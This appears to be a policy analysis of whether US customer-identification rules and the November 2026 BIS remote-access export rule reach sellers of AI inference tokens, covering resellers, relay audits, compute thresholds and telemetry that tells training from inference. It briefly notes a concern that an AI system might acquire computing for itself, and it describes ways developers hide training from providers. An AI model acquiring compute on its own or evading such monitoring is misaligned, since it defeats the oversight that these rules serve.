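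### Whether a host resells the chips it rents

A host that rents its chips from an American cloud company holds an IaaS account. The cloud company would have to verify a foreign host and its owners, or establish that an American host has only American owners. Either way, it would learn nothing about the people who buy the host's tokens.

The host would have to identify its own customers if it were a "reseller". The proposal defines a reseller as a person with a "Reseller Account", which is an IaaS account for someone who will offer "those products" to a third party, "in whole or in part". A host arguably does this, because each prompt takes up a little of the rented chip's time and "in part" suggests that small shares count.

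Selling tokens probably does not count as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). "Those products" are IaaS products, and the host's customers do not receive one because they cannot run their own software. Otherwise, a Lisbon bakery that rents a server for its website would become a reseller when a customer used the site to place an order. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked BIS to say so expressly. It gave the example of a firm that buys server capacity to build an application where users can upload information but cannot deploy software. It also objected that the proposal gives no guidance on how much a company must add to the capacity it buys to turn it into a different service. An inference host adds the model, the program that runs it and the system that meters and bills each request, which seems enough to make it a different service.

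The preamble would exempt an American's account from verification only as long as nobody resells the account, "or a portion" of it, to a foreign person. If tokens counted as a portion of the account, an American host would lose that exemption as soon as it sold tokens to a foreign customer.

The answer can also differ within one company. A host that rents a hundred chips, uses ninety to sell tokens and sublets the other ten by the hour is a reseller for those ten. It would need an identification program, but only for the customers who rent those chips.

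Ansari argues that identification duties could extend from training to inference because the companies that allocate training clusters also serve inference requests. That is true of a large cloud company that sells access to models itself, but not of a host on rented chips, where one company controls the hardware and another takes the requests. Ansari also cites Alexander's objection that capable open-weight models make large cloud companies partly obsolete as chokepoints, because people can run the models in so many places. Ansari infers that rules aimed only at the largest cloud companies would leave the use of open-weight models ungoverned. Under the 2024 proposal, this would happen even when one of those companies owns the chips, since its duty to identify customers would end with the host.

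### Routers and foreign hosts

A router buys tokens from hosts and resells them, but the proposal would treat it as a reseller only if tokens are an IaaS product. If they are not, the proposal would not require an American router or the hosts it buys from to identify anyone.

Under the wider reading, almost every company in the supply chain would have a duty. An American router would count as a provider and would have to verify its foreign customers. A foreign router would count as a foreign reseller, and each American host that supplied it would be responsible for its identification program. A company that builds a language-learning app on a router's tokens would face the question hosts face now, of whether it is passing on what it bought or selling something new.

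Under the proposal, only a US person can be an "IaaS provider". On any reading, that excludes a host in Singapore that owns its machines and keeps them there, as well as an American host's Irish subsidiary that owns its machines and keeps them in Ireland. The proposal is less clear about a foreign host with its own machines in Virginia. The host's product would qualify as American because it operates on US territory, but the host would have duties only if it is a "person located in the United States", and the proposal does not explain when a foreign company with a US data centre meets that description.

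Suppose someone in Lisbon buys tokens from an American router, which forwards the request to a host in Singapore. The host runs the model on servers in Texas that it rents from an American cloud company. On the narrow reading, the cloud company verifies the host and its owners, and nobody has to identify the buyer in Lisbon. On the wide reading, the cloud company must also make sure that the host identifies its customers. The host then establishes that the router is American, and the router verifies the buyer. The requirement that the host identify its customers is weak, because the duties about foreign resellers come from Order 14110, which has been revoked. The router's own duty to verify the buyer would survive.

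### What a reseller's label reveals

Duties that pass down a chain of sellers depend on each seller knowing who is next to it in the chain. Several studies in 2026 examined companies, often called relays, that resell access to AI models. Relays work like routers, but many do not disclose where they send requests. Most of the evidence concerns closed models, which only the developer and its partners may sell, so these resellers have more to hide than resellers of open-weight models.

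The relay's own identity is often unknown. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", services that resell closed models in countries where the developer does not offer them and do not document their source. The search began with web addresses in the published code of papers from two AI conferences and followed them to other projects. It found 17 services, which 187 research papers had used. Fifteen had individual operators who gave no transparent information about who they were. Only one had a valid company registration, and four had closed by the time the paper was written. The sample excludes OpenRouter, which discloses its routing, and is weak evidence about established companies. But an American developer or host that had to identify its business customers and their owners would find it hard to do business with many of these services.

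The researchers then tested three of the services in depth. Of 24 models on offer, 11 failed a test that compares a model's style of answering with the genuine model's, and three more deviated substantially. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Such tests can suggest that a reseller has substituted a cheaper model but cannot prove which model answered.

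Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, devised a more reliable test. They ask a model about facts so obscure that it barely knows them, and keep the questions it answers the same way every time, even if wrongly. Other models rarely make the same set of mistakes. In trials where the researchers knew which model was running, the method caught all 155 substitutions that would have made commercial sense and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models. When they tested 28 models sold through six relays, seven did not match the model advertised. Six of those were supposed to be Claude models, which are expensive. The seventh was one of four copies of GLM-4.7, an open-weight model. All four copies of DeepSeek-V3.2, which is also open-weight, passed. This fits the idea that sellers have little reason to fake a model that is already cheap, though the numbers are small.

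A more recent audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covers newer models and also examines billing. The team bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 relays that let an individual sign up with a card or PayPal and a deposit of $15 or less. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave answers that differed from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, a gap that large could arise by chance about 7% of the time. In the worst case, a model sold as Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, while the official version answered all of them correctly.

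The test could also miss substitutions. When the researchers simulated a seller who secretly answered a quarter of GPT-6 Astra requests with the related model GPT-6 Luna, they detected it only 4% of the time. When they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model, seven gained or lost a warning.

Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether those relays had added hidden text to the prompts or counted tokens differently. At one service, they could compare the surplus with the account balance and found that the customer had paid for it. A rule that exempted buyers below some number of tokens would therefore depend on figures that the seller controls.

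The label is therefore a poor guide for customers to what they are buying, and a developer or host may know even less about who the customers are. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source programs for running relays and connected them to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each program gave its customers separate keys, but by default none tied a customer to a separate key with the company that supplies the model, so many customers can reach the supplier under one name. Even a careful operator could not entirely avoid this, because Anthropic lets an organisation divide its direct access into at most 100 workspaces, and a relay with more customers than that has to put some of them together. The exception is a customer who brings their own key, because they have an account with the supplier, which can identify them without the relay's help.

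Even a well-known router sometimes withholds the name of the company behind a model. On 20 August 2026, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter with a note that its operator had chosen to remain anonymous. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, counts 20 such releases by nine companies in 2025 and 2026, one of which stayed anonymous for more than eight months. Users tried about 300 times to get Ox Alpha to reveal its maker, without success. Xi compared its technical settings, and the way it divides text into tokens, with those of known models, and concluded on 23 August that it belonged to the GLM-5.3 line of the Chinese developer Z.AI. The company confirmed this three days later. OpenRouter presumably knew, but for six days its customers could not tell from the listing whether the company running the model was American or foreign, or which country the machines were in.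 Under the 2024 proposal, those two facts determine whether a provider has any duties.

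## Why the training report does not catch inference

The other half of the 2024 proposal would make American IaaS providers tell the government when a foreign customer trains a powerful AI model. A company that sells only tokens is probably not an IaaS provider, so it would have nothing to file. Even if it were one, running a finished model is not training, and hardly any customer could buy enough inference to match the computing the government had in mind. The boundary is less clear for fine-tuning, for training methods that consist largely of inference, and for customers who buy a model's answers to train another model.

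### What a provider would have to report

Under the draft regulation from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a provider must report any "covered transaction" it knows about. A covered transaction is one with or on behalf of a foreign person that "results or could result in" training a certain kind of large AI model.

The training report covers only models that can help with cyberattacks, for instance by finding vulnerabilities or choosing targets. A model must also either meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or have other "technical parameters of concern". A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or could easily be modified to be. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to publish the exact technical conditions later,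 and any model that met them would count. One condition it mentioned was the amount of computing used for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

The draft defines training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". This sets no minimum size and does not mention weights, so it could be read to cover some ordinary prompts. A customer who puts ten worked examples into a prompt often gets better answers. Researchers call this "in-context learning", although the weights stay the same, and under a literal reading of the definition the model has learned from data. BIS is very unlikely to have meant this, because ordinary prompts would then become training runs, each with its own start date, completion date and type of chip to report.

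BIS took its knowledge standard from export-control law. A provider has knowledge if it is sure of a fact or aware that the fact is highly probable, and it cannot get around this standard by deliberately avoiding the facts. BIS also asked the public which warning signs should create a presumption that a foreign customer is training a large model.

The draft gives four examples of covered transactions:

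- A foreign company signs a contract to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines.
- An American company invests in a foreign one, partly in credits for computing, and has reason to believe that the recipient will use them for such training.
- An American company is training a smaller model for a foreign customer and discovers along the way that the model will qualify after all.
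- An American company trains a qualifying model for a foreign customer in a data centre that someone else owns. The company doing the training must report it.

In each example, an American company either supplies the computing for training or does the training itself. None involves the use of a finished model.

The draft regulation penalises only the failure to file reports that it requires, and it requires them only for training. One sentence in the preamble, which looks loosely drafted, could be read to cover inference too. It describes a violation as failing to report a transaction that might lead to a customer "obtaining or using" a large model, and anyone who buys tokens uses a model.

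The provider would have 15 calendar days to report. The report would have to include much the same customer details as the identification program collects, and name the ultimate beneficial owner. It would also have to estimate the number of operations in the training run, give the expected dates and the type of chip, and describe how the weights are protected. Finally, it would have to include any security incident in the past four years that gave someone unauthorised access to weights or source code. The provider would have to ask the customer about these incidents because it could not learn of them from its own machines.

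The words "could result in" might extend the reporting requirement to some customers who do no training. For example, a foreign inference host that rents tens of thousands of American chips could train a large model on them, so a cautious provider might report the contract even if the host says it only sells tokens. The knowledge standard should limit such reports, but the draft does not explain how that standard applies to training that only "could" happen. Even if the provider did file a report, it would describe the host and not the people who buy its tokens.

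### The threshold in operations and in tokens

The draft regulation sets no threshold in computing operations. Order 14110, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), set an interim threshold until Commerce chose its own, but that threshold lapsed when President Trump revoked the order. A model qualified if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster housed in a single data centre, with network connections of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. A developer who split the work between two data centres could arguably have passed 10^26 operations without meeting the cluster condition.

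*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training run of this size would take around 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days. At DigitalOcean's price of $4.41 per chip per hour, that would cost about $570 million.

How many tokens would take as much computing? The standard estimate, which *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) uses, is 2 operations per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the relevant number is that of the "active" parameters. For a model with 37 billion of them, the calculation is:

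2 × 37 billion = 74 billion operations per token

10^26 ÷ 74 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10^15 tokens

That is 1.4 quadrillion tokens. The estimate leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, so the true number would be somewhat lower.

The host Doubleword offers two DeepSeek models, one a little larger than this and one much smaller. The smaller has 13 billion active parameters and costs $0.18 per million output tokens, according to Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*. The larger has 49 billion, according to Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, and Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists its August release at $3.96.

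| Model | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10^26 operations | Cost at output prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 3.8 quadrillion | $690 million |
| Model in the calculation above | 37 billion | 1.4 quadrillion | $240 million to $5.4 billion, at the prices of the other two |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 1.0 quadrillion | $4.0 billion |

A customer could pay less by sending mostly long prompts, since input tokens are cheaper, and by waiting up to a day for the answers. V4 Flash then costs as little as $0.05 per million tokens, which lowers the total to about $190 million. The price of a token is a poor guide to the computing it requires, since V4 Pro costs 22 times as much as V4 Flash but uses less than four times as many operations per token.

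These quantities are far beyond what ordinary customers use. OpenRouter's average customer, at roughly a million tokens a day, would need 3.7 million years to use 1.4 quadrillion tokens. All of OpenRouter's customers together would need about four and a half months. Only the largest AI companies work on a bigger scale. According to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, Google's models process over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, enough to reach 1.4 quadrillion in about two weeks. A foreign company that processed that many tokens on rented American chips would still not have trained a model.

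Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. The model first processes the text, as in inference, which takes 2 operations. It then works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many, according to Rahman and Tajdari (2026) in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Suppose a customer fine-tunes the 37-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times. That is 30 million tokens and about 6.7 × 10^18 operations. It would take 15 million such runs to reach 10^26 operations.

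The same amount of computing would process 90 million tokens in inference, which would cost between $16 and $360 at the output prices above. A customer who spends a few hundred dollars on tokens can therefore use more computing than one who fine-tunes a model, but only fine-tuning counts as training.

### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and bought answers

The size condition in the reporting duty applies to the model, not to the customer's run, so even a small fine-tuning run might have to be reported. If someone takes a model that needed more than 10^26 operations to pre-train and fine-tunes it on 10,000 examples, a large model has learned from data. On that reading, the provider would have to report a job that costs a few hundred dollars. The interim threshold also allows a narrower reading, because it describes a model trained on a very powerful cluster, which a small fine-tuning run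 doesn't need. Commerce could have settled the question when it published its technical conditions.

Most open-weight models would probably have fallen below the interim training-compute threshold anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, would exceed it only if its developer had trained it on about 340 trillion tokens.

A company that sells only fine-tuning probably isn't an IaaS provider, so it would have no duty to report. If it also rents out servers, it is an IaaS provider, and its fine-tuning jobs could also count as covered transactions. The draft does not require that a covered transaction involve an IaaS product, and in two of its examples the American company does the training itself.

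Reinforcement learning is a harder case because it is clearly training, but most of the time it takes is spent on inference. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The adjusted model then writes new answers, using the same kind of software that hosts use to serve customers.

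*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which generating answers took between roughly 70% and over 90% of training time. In the paper's own smaller tests, with shorter answers, it took 49% to 58%. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a model learning to program and 91% for one learning mathematics. The share rose above 95% when answers could run to 32,000 tokens or more.

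Inference makes up a smaller share of the run when measured in operations instead of time. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes about 6, so if the developer trains on everything the model writes, inference accounts for only a quarter of the operations. Inference takes so long because the model writes one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory or for the longest answers to finish. A provider that measures chip time could therefore see mostly inference in a run whose operations are mostly training.

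Some of these projects are small. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes Cantonese language models in two sizes. Their main reinforcement learning stage took 1,697 chip-hours, compared with 327 for several other kinds of training combined, and writing answers took up over 80% of the time in each step. If the chips were comparable to H100s, Heim and colleagues' estimate implies that a run of 10^26 operations would take about 76,000 times as many chip-hours.

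A foreign developer could also split up the training, renting American chips to generate the model's answers and updating the weights on machines elsewhere. The arrangement probably still "results in" training, but the American provider would see only inference and might have no reason to know about the rest. A customer who buys tokens from a listed model cannot train that model this way, because the host does not change its weights. The customer would need a host that accepts uploaded weights and replaces them regularly. The host would not have to replace them after every update, since some training systems can use answers from a slightly older version of the model.

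Developers can also pay for a strong model's answers and train another model to imitate them, which is known as distillation. Developers of closed models have reported campaigns to copy their models this way. A billion output tokens from DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $3,960 at Doubleword's price and take about 10^20 operations, a millionth of the interim threshold. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on them would take about twice as many operations. The buyer could do that training on machines in any country, and the host would see only a large number of queries.

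Selling those answers "could result in" training, if the phrase is read literally. But a host usually can't tell whether a customer wants them for training or for, say, a customer service app, and the new model may well be too small to qualify. The case for reporting would be stronger if a foreign developer told an American cloud company that it needed a trillion tokens of text to train its next large model, because the company would then have knowledge. Even so, it would have to report only if a transaction "results in" training when the seller supplies the data instead of the computing, and none of BIS's examples covers this situation.

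### Telling training from inference

Before the proposal, Brad Smith of Microsoft had called for KYC-style rules in AI, and Egan and Heim had developed the idea into a detailed scheme for making cloud companies identify customers who train large models. They wanted a threshold in total operations because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert hours into operations. They suggested that governments might later oversee the computing behind inference to regulate how companies deploy models. They also considered that an AI system might try to acquire computing for itself, and wanted a legitimate legal entity behind every customer.

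Heim and colleagues then asked how a provider could check what a large customer is doing without reading its code or data. They suggested starting with billing records. A customer who rents tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network for three months could be training a frontier model, while one who rents eight could not. The provider could then look at power use, traffic between machines and how busy the chips are. They expected chips used in large-scale training to stay busy at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. A host that answers customers' requests, by contrast, has to communicate with the outside world constantly.

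The researchers interviewed six commercial providers and found that the providers often already collect such data to improve their services. They proposed that large customers declare what they are doing, and that providers compare the declaration with the measurements and investigate further when the result is unclear.

Heim and colleagues had limited evidence that this would work. They cited software that sorted AI workloads among ten model designs with 95% accuracy, which is a different task from separating training from inference. The data came mostly from jobs that researchers ran themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues also warned that a 5% error rate might be too high if each false alarm meant reporting an innocent customer to the government.

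More recent studies test the distinction directly. Rahman and Tajdari used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power and temperature, and separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured a single chip's power draw from outside and told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. These results are much better than those Heim and colleagues had, but neither study tested a cluster as large as those the training report was meant for.

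*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the use of more precise numbers is not a reliable sign of training, because developers have trained large models at low precision. It considers repeated changes to the weights in a chip's memory a more promising sign. These changes might also expose reinforcement learning, in which even the machines that only write answers receive new weights.

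Better detection would help a provider decide when to file a training report, but it would do little to identify people who buy tokens. An inference host already knows that its customers are doing inference. The cloud company that rents chips to the host could confirm from the power readings that the chips are running inference, and it would then have no training to report.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to distinguish, which may make the distinction an unreliable boundary for regulation. Even if providers could always tell the two apart, developers could still get around training thresholds. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list ways to do this, including the use of unusually large amounts of computing during inference. A developer could keep a model's training below 10^26 operations and compensate with more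 computing at inference. Some of the model's ability would then come from the tokens customers buy, and no provider would have to report either the training or the use. Ansari concludes from this literature that training thresholds are still useful for choosing which models to examine more closely, but that inference needs its own rules.

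## How export controls treat remote access to chips

Export controls come closer to covering inference than the 2024 proposal does. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts how much computing power data centres abroad may provide to companies from China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies the rule by citing the danger of "training or running" advanced models, and a company that buys tokens is paying someone to run a model for it. But the rule applies to companies, not individuals, and starts at computing power equal to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Only a very large customer would reach that threshold alone, although many smaller ones might if BIS counts them together.

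### Why renting a chip was not an export

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, require a licence to send some goods, software and technical information to certain places and people. They have covered advanced AI chips since October 2022, so a seller needs a licence to ship an H100 to a company in Shanghai. If the same company rents an H100 in Malaysia by the hour, the chip stays in Malaysia, and it is unclear whether anyone has exported anything.

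In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also held that a company that put a program on an American server and let foreigners use it over the internet had not exported the program, as long as the users could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

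That describes the sale of tokens fairly well, since the model stays on the host's machines and the customer receives only its output. The condition about controlled technology might occasionally cause problems, because a model's answer could contain technical information that needs an export licence. There is little point in controlling access to the software when the model is open-weight, but the government can still control the chips.

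BIS knew about the gap by October 2023, when it responded to a comment that its chip rules might let China rent the equivalent of a supercomputer. *Throwing Away the Toaster* (National Law Review, 2025), by a lawyer at the firm Sheppard Mullin, quotes the reply, in which BIS said it was concerned and was still considering what to do. Three months later, BIS published the 2024 proposal, which used emergency powers instead of export law. It would have required providers to identify foreign customers, but not to get a licence to serve them.

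### The AI Diffusion Rule and its rescission

In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS tried to close the gap with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that treated groups of countries differently. It also created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of certain AI models, and presumed that some IaaS services would lead to an unauthorised export of such weights.

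The presumption was a way around the 2009 opinion. A Chinese company that rents chips abroad to train a powerful model will presumably want to take the weights home. If the weights need a licence, the cloud company that rented out the chips has helped to export them, whether or not renting out a chip is itself an export. This reasoning works only for training. A customer who buys tokens never receives weights, so the presumption would not have covered token sales.

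BIS delayed the compliance date so that companies could study the rule and comment on it. In May 2025, before enforcing the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The Sheppard Mullin lawyer concluded that, after the rescission, no American export control would restrict IaaS, and a company that had obtained its chips lawfully could rent them out to develop AI in China.

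BIS published three guidance documents with the announcement. In one, it warned companies against Huawei's Ascend 910 chips, and in another it restated existing restrictions on who may use American chips and for what. The third covered diversion, meaning the resale of chips to buyers who could not have got a licence. The lawyer took the guidance to mean that chip sellers should investigate cloud companies more closely when there were warning signs, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule had put some of that work on the cloud companies themselves. The lawyer also correctly predicted that a replacement rule would restrict cloud providers in some way.

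### Identification as a condition of selling chips to China

The next change loosened the controls on shipments and tightened those on remote use. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, changed how the bureau reviews applications to sell certain chips to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) treats the new policy as a decision to sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The institute expected the sales to help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but not to change China's efforts to replace American chips.

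The sales come with conditions. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips, although a representative sample of each batch is enough, according to the law firm Pillsbury. For each product, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers. The company that receives the chips must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely, according to the Federal Register. Applicants must also list certain remote users.

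An American regulation thus requires a data centre in China to identify its customers, though none yet requires this of a data centre in Virginia. The aim is narrower than in banking, since the procedures are meant to keep out parties that export law already bars. Even so, a Chinese host that sold tokens from licensed H200s to anyone with an email address could hardly claim to be screening its customers. It would have to argue that buying tokens does not count as remote access, a question that also arises under the November rule.

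The institute observes that limits on remote access turn export control into managing how companies accumulate and use computing power over time. An official can examine a shipment once, before it leaves, but a data centre gains and loses customers every day, and existing customers change what they do.

### The bill in Congress

The *Remote Access Security Act* would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the export regulations, to give BIS explicit power over remote use. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced their own *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) the month before. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. If it does not become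 law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The bill defines remote access broadly. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* reproduces an official summary, under which remote access includes a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection such as the internet. Read literally, this would cover a person in Lisbon who buys inference by sending prompts to a chip in Texas, but it would also cover anyone abroad who opens a web page on an American server. The bill lets Commerce decide what to control. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes a power to require licences for remote access to controlled items, so ordinary web servers would presumably not be covered.

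If BIS wanted to regulate inference, the bill would be more useful than its present powers because a "foreign person" can be an individual and the item can be in the United States. The November rule seems to leave out both individuals and chips that never leave the country.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS announced the remote access rule on 15 November 2026, without waiting for the Senate, in the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The press release credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and abolishes the export category for model weights.

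The rule adds section 744.24 to the regulations, which attaches the duty to the chips. Anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that gives covered companies "direct or indirect access" to a "significant volume" of computing power. BIS decides applications case by case. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of an industry newsletter, describes the rule as treating remote access to powerful chips as an export, which is a fair account of its effect but not of its legal method.

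A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. China, including Hong Kong, is the most important of these. "Significant" means that the chips concerned add up to more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of a chip's computing power.

The duty can also arise long after the sale. If a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later starts to provide that much computing to covered companies, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says this applies even to someone who played no part in the original sale. A change of customers can therefore count as a transfer of the chips even if nobody moves them. Wiley thinks BIS has considerably narrowed its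 old position on cloud computing but has not entirely abandoned it.

American law can reach a data centre in Malaysia because the United States claims jurisdiction over many chips made abroad with American technology, and the rule maintains that claim worldwide. A foreign product with only a small share of controlled American content is usually exempt from the regulations. Morrison Foerster notes that companies cannot rely on this exemption for these chips, so building them into a foreign-made server does not avoid the regulations.

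Data centres that were already providing this much computing to covered companies before 19 November have 90 days to obtain a licence, until 17 February 2027 by AIAIAI.FYI's count, or they "face future export restrictions". The threat is odd because it would hurt a host that needs new chips every year much more than one that already has all the chips it wants. BIS may have chosen it because many of these data centres acquired their chips lawfully and could point to the 2009 opinion. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments significant but contestable.

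BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the models that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it does not think they pose the same threat. The exemption depends on how the chips are used. For example, a Chinese video company might rent 2,000 H100s in Thailand and use 1,500 to recommend videos and 500 to run a chatbot. If BIS counts only the 500, the company is below the threshold. But the data centre's operator would have to know how the company divides the chips, and the company could change the division overnight.

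Separately, the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. A Singaporean inference host therefore needs a licence for any advanced chips it adds in Singapore, even if it has no Chinese customers. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Nvidia told its partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

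The rule is an "interim final rule", meaning it is binding now but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing across sites, so both may change.

### Whether buying tokens counts as access

Whether the rule covers inference is a separate question from whether it covers buying tokens. A Chinese AI company that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to run its own chatbot is doing inference, and the rule almost certainly covers it, because the company has direct access to the chips and BIS lists running models among its concerns. The exemption also suggests that the rule covers inference, since recommending a video is mostly inference and BIS would have had less reason to exempt it if the rule covered only training.

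A company that buys tokens does not control any chips. It sends text to a host, which decides where to process it. There is a decent argument that the company has access to a model, not to computing power, and BIS's old position was that using somebody else's software over the internet exports nothing. The word "indirect" does not settle the matter, because it clearly covers subletting, which need not involve tokens. If a Singaporean company rents 2,000 chips and sublets them to a company in Shanghai, the data centre gives the Shanghai company indirect access. In its opening summary of the rule, BIS also describes stopping companies from using American chips "to train advanced SI models", which they cannot do by sending prompts to a listed model.

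The rule's wording supports a broader reading, because it covers computing power provided "to or for" a covered company. A host that spends a day answering one company's prompts has, in the ordinary sense, used its chips for that company. The narrow reading would also make the rule easy to avoid. A Chinese company could give its model to a friendly host in Malaysia, have the host sell access to it by the token, and buy every token itself. It would get the same answers from the same chips as before, but be billed differently.

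BIS would be unlikely to accept that arrangement, and the words "indirect" and "for" give it enough grounds to object. The better reading is probably that buying tokens can count as access to computing power, and that the threshold, not the form of the contract, excludes most customers. This reading is strongest for a dedicated endpoint, where the host reserves particular chips for one customer and knows exactly how many, and weakest for a customer whose prompts share chips with those of thousands of other people. The wording does not require this reading, so a host with large Chinese customers would be wise to ask BIS.

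Access to chips by a model's developer is different from access by the model's users. When a host in Malaysia downloads DeepSeek's weights and sells tokens to Europeans, it provides computing to the Europeans, even though a Chinese company made the model. One might argue that the host works "for" DeepSeek if it pays DeepSeek a share of the revenue, but without such a payment the argument is weak. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the newsletter SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train their models in China and run them overseas. By publishing the weights, a developer can let others run its model overseas without renting chips there itself.

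### From 12,000,000 TPP to tokens

TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or half as many on 16-bit numbers, so its score is the same either way:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The threshold corresponds to 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. If chips were twice as fast, half as many would reach it. The threshold is low compared with the one for training in President Biden's 2023 order. Heim and colleagues estimate that 760 H100s would need more than 19 years to complete a training run that reached the order's threshold.

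How many tokens can 760 H100s produce in a day? The arithmetic gives an upper limit. Together the chips can do 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, needs about 26 billion operations per token:

1.5 × 10^18 ÷ 26 billion ≈ 58 million tokens per second

58 million × 86,400 seconds ≈ 5 trillion tokens per day

No host gets near this, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, especially when a model is generating output rather than reading input. Prices give a rough idea of the lower end. At DigitalOcean's $4.41 per chip-hour, 760 H100s cost about $80,000 a day. To cover that rent at DigitalOcean's price of $0.28 per million tokens of V4 Flash output, a host would have to sell about 290 billion tokens a day. Real capacity is therefore probably between 290 billion and 5 trillion tokens a day, and likely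 nearer the bottom for a host that sells mostly output.

At the lower figure, keeping the 760 chips busy would take about 290,000 average OpenRouter customers, or one company spending about $29 million a year on V4 Flash. Few companies buy tokens on that scale, but a large Chinese internet company with an AI feature in a popular app might. For a bigger model, $80,000 buys fewer tokens. It buys only 20 billion output tokens from DeepSeek V4 Pro at Doubleword's price of $3.96 per million.

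These figures assume that the customer's use is spread evenly over the day. TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how much work they have done, so it doesn't naturally apply to a customer who owns no share of any chip. Suppose a company has V4 Flash process 12 billion tokens in one hour and none for the rest of the day. On the lower estimate, it occupies 760 chips for that hour and pays about $3,400. The company is over the threshold if BIS looks at the busiest hour, but its daily average is equivalent to about 32 chips.

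A third method would count every chip that a customer's prompts might reach. Any Chinese company with a $5 balance at a host with 1,000 H100s would then exceed the threshold, which BIS cannot sensibly have intended. These difficulties mostly disappear when a customer rents whole chips, which suggests the drafters were thinking of rented chips when they chose the measure.

### One customer or all of them together

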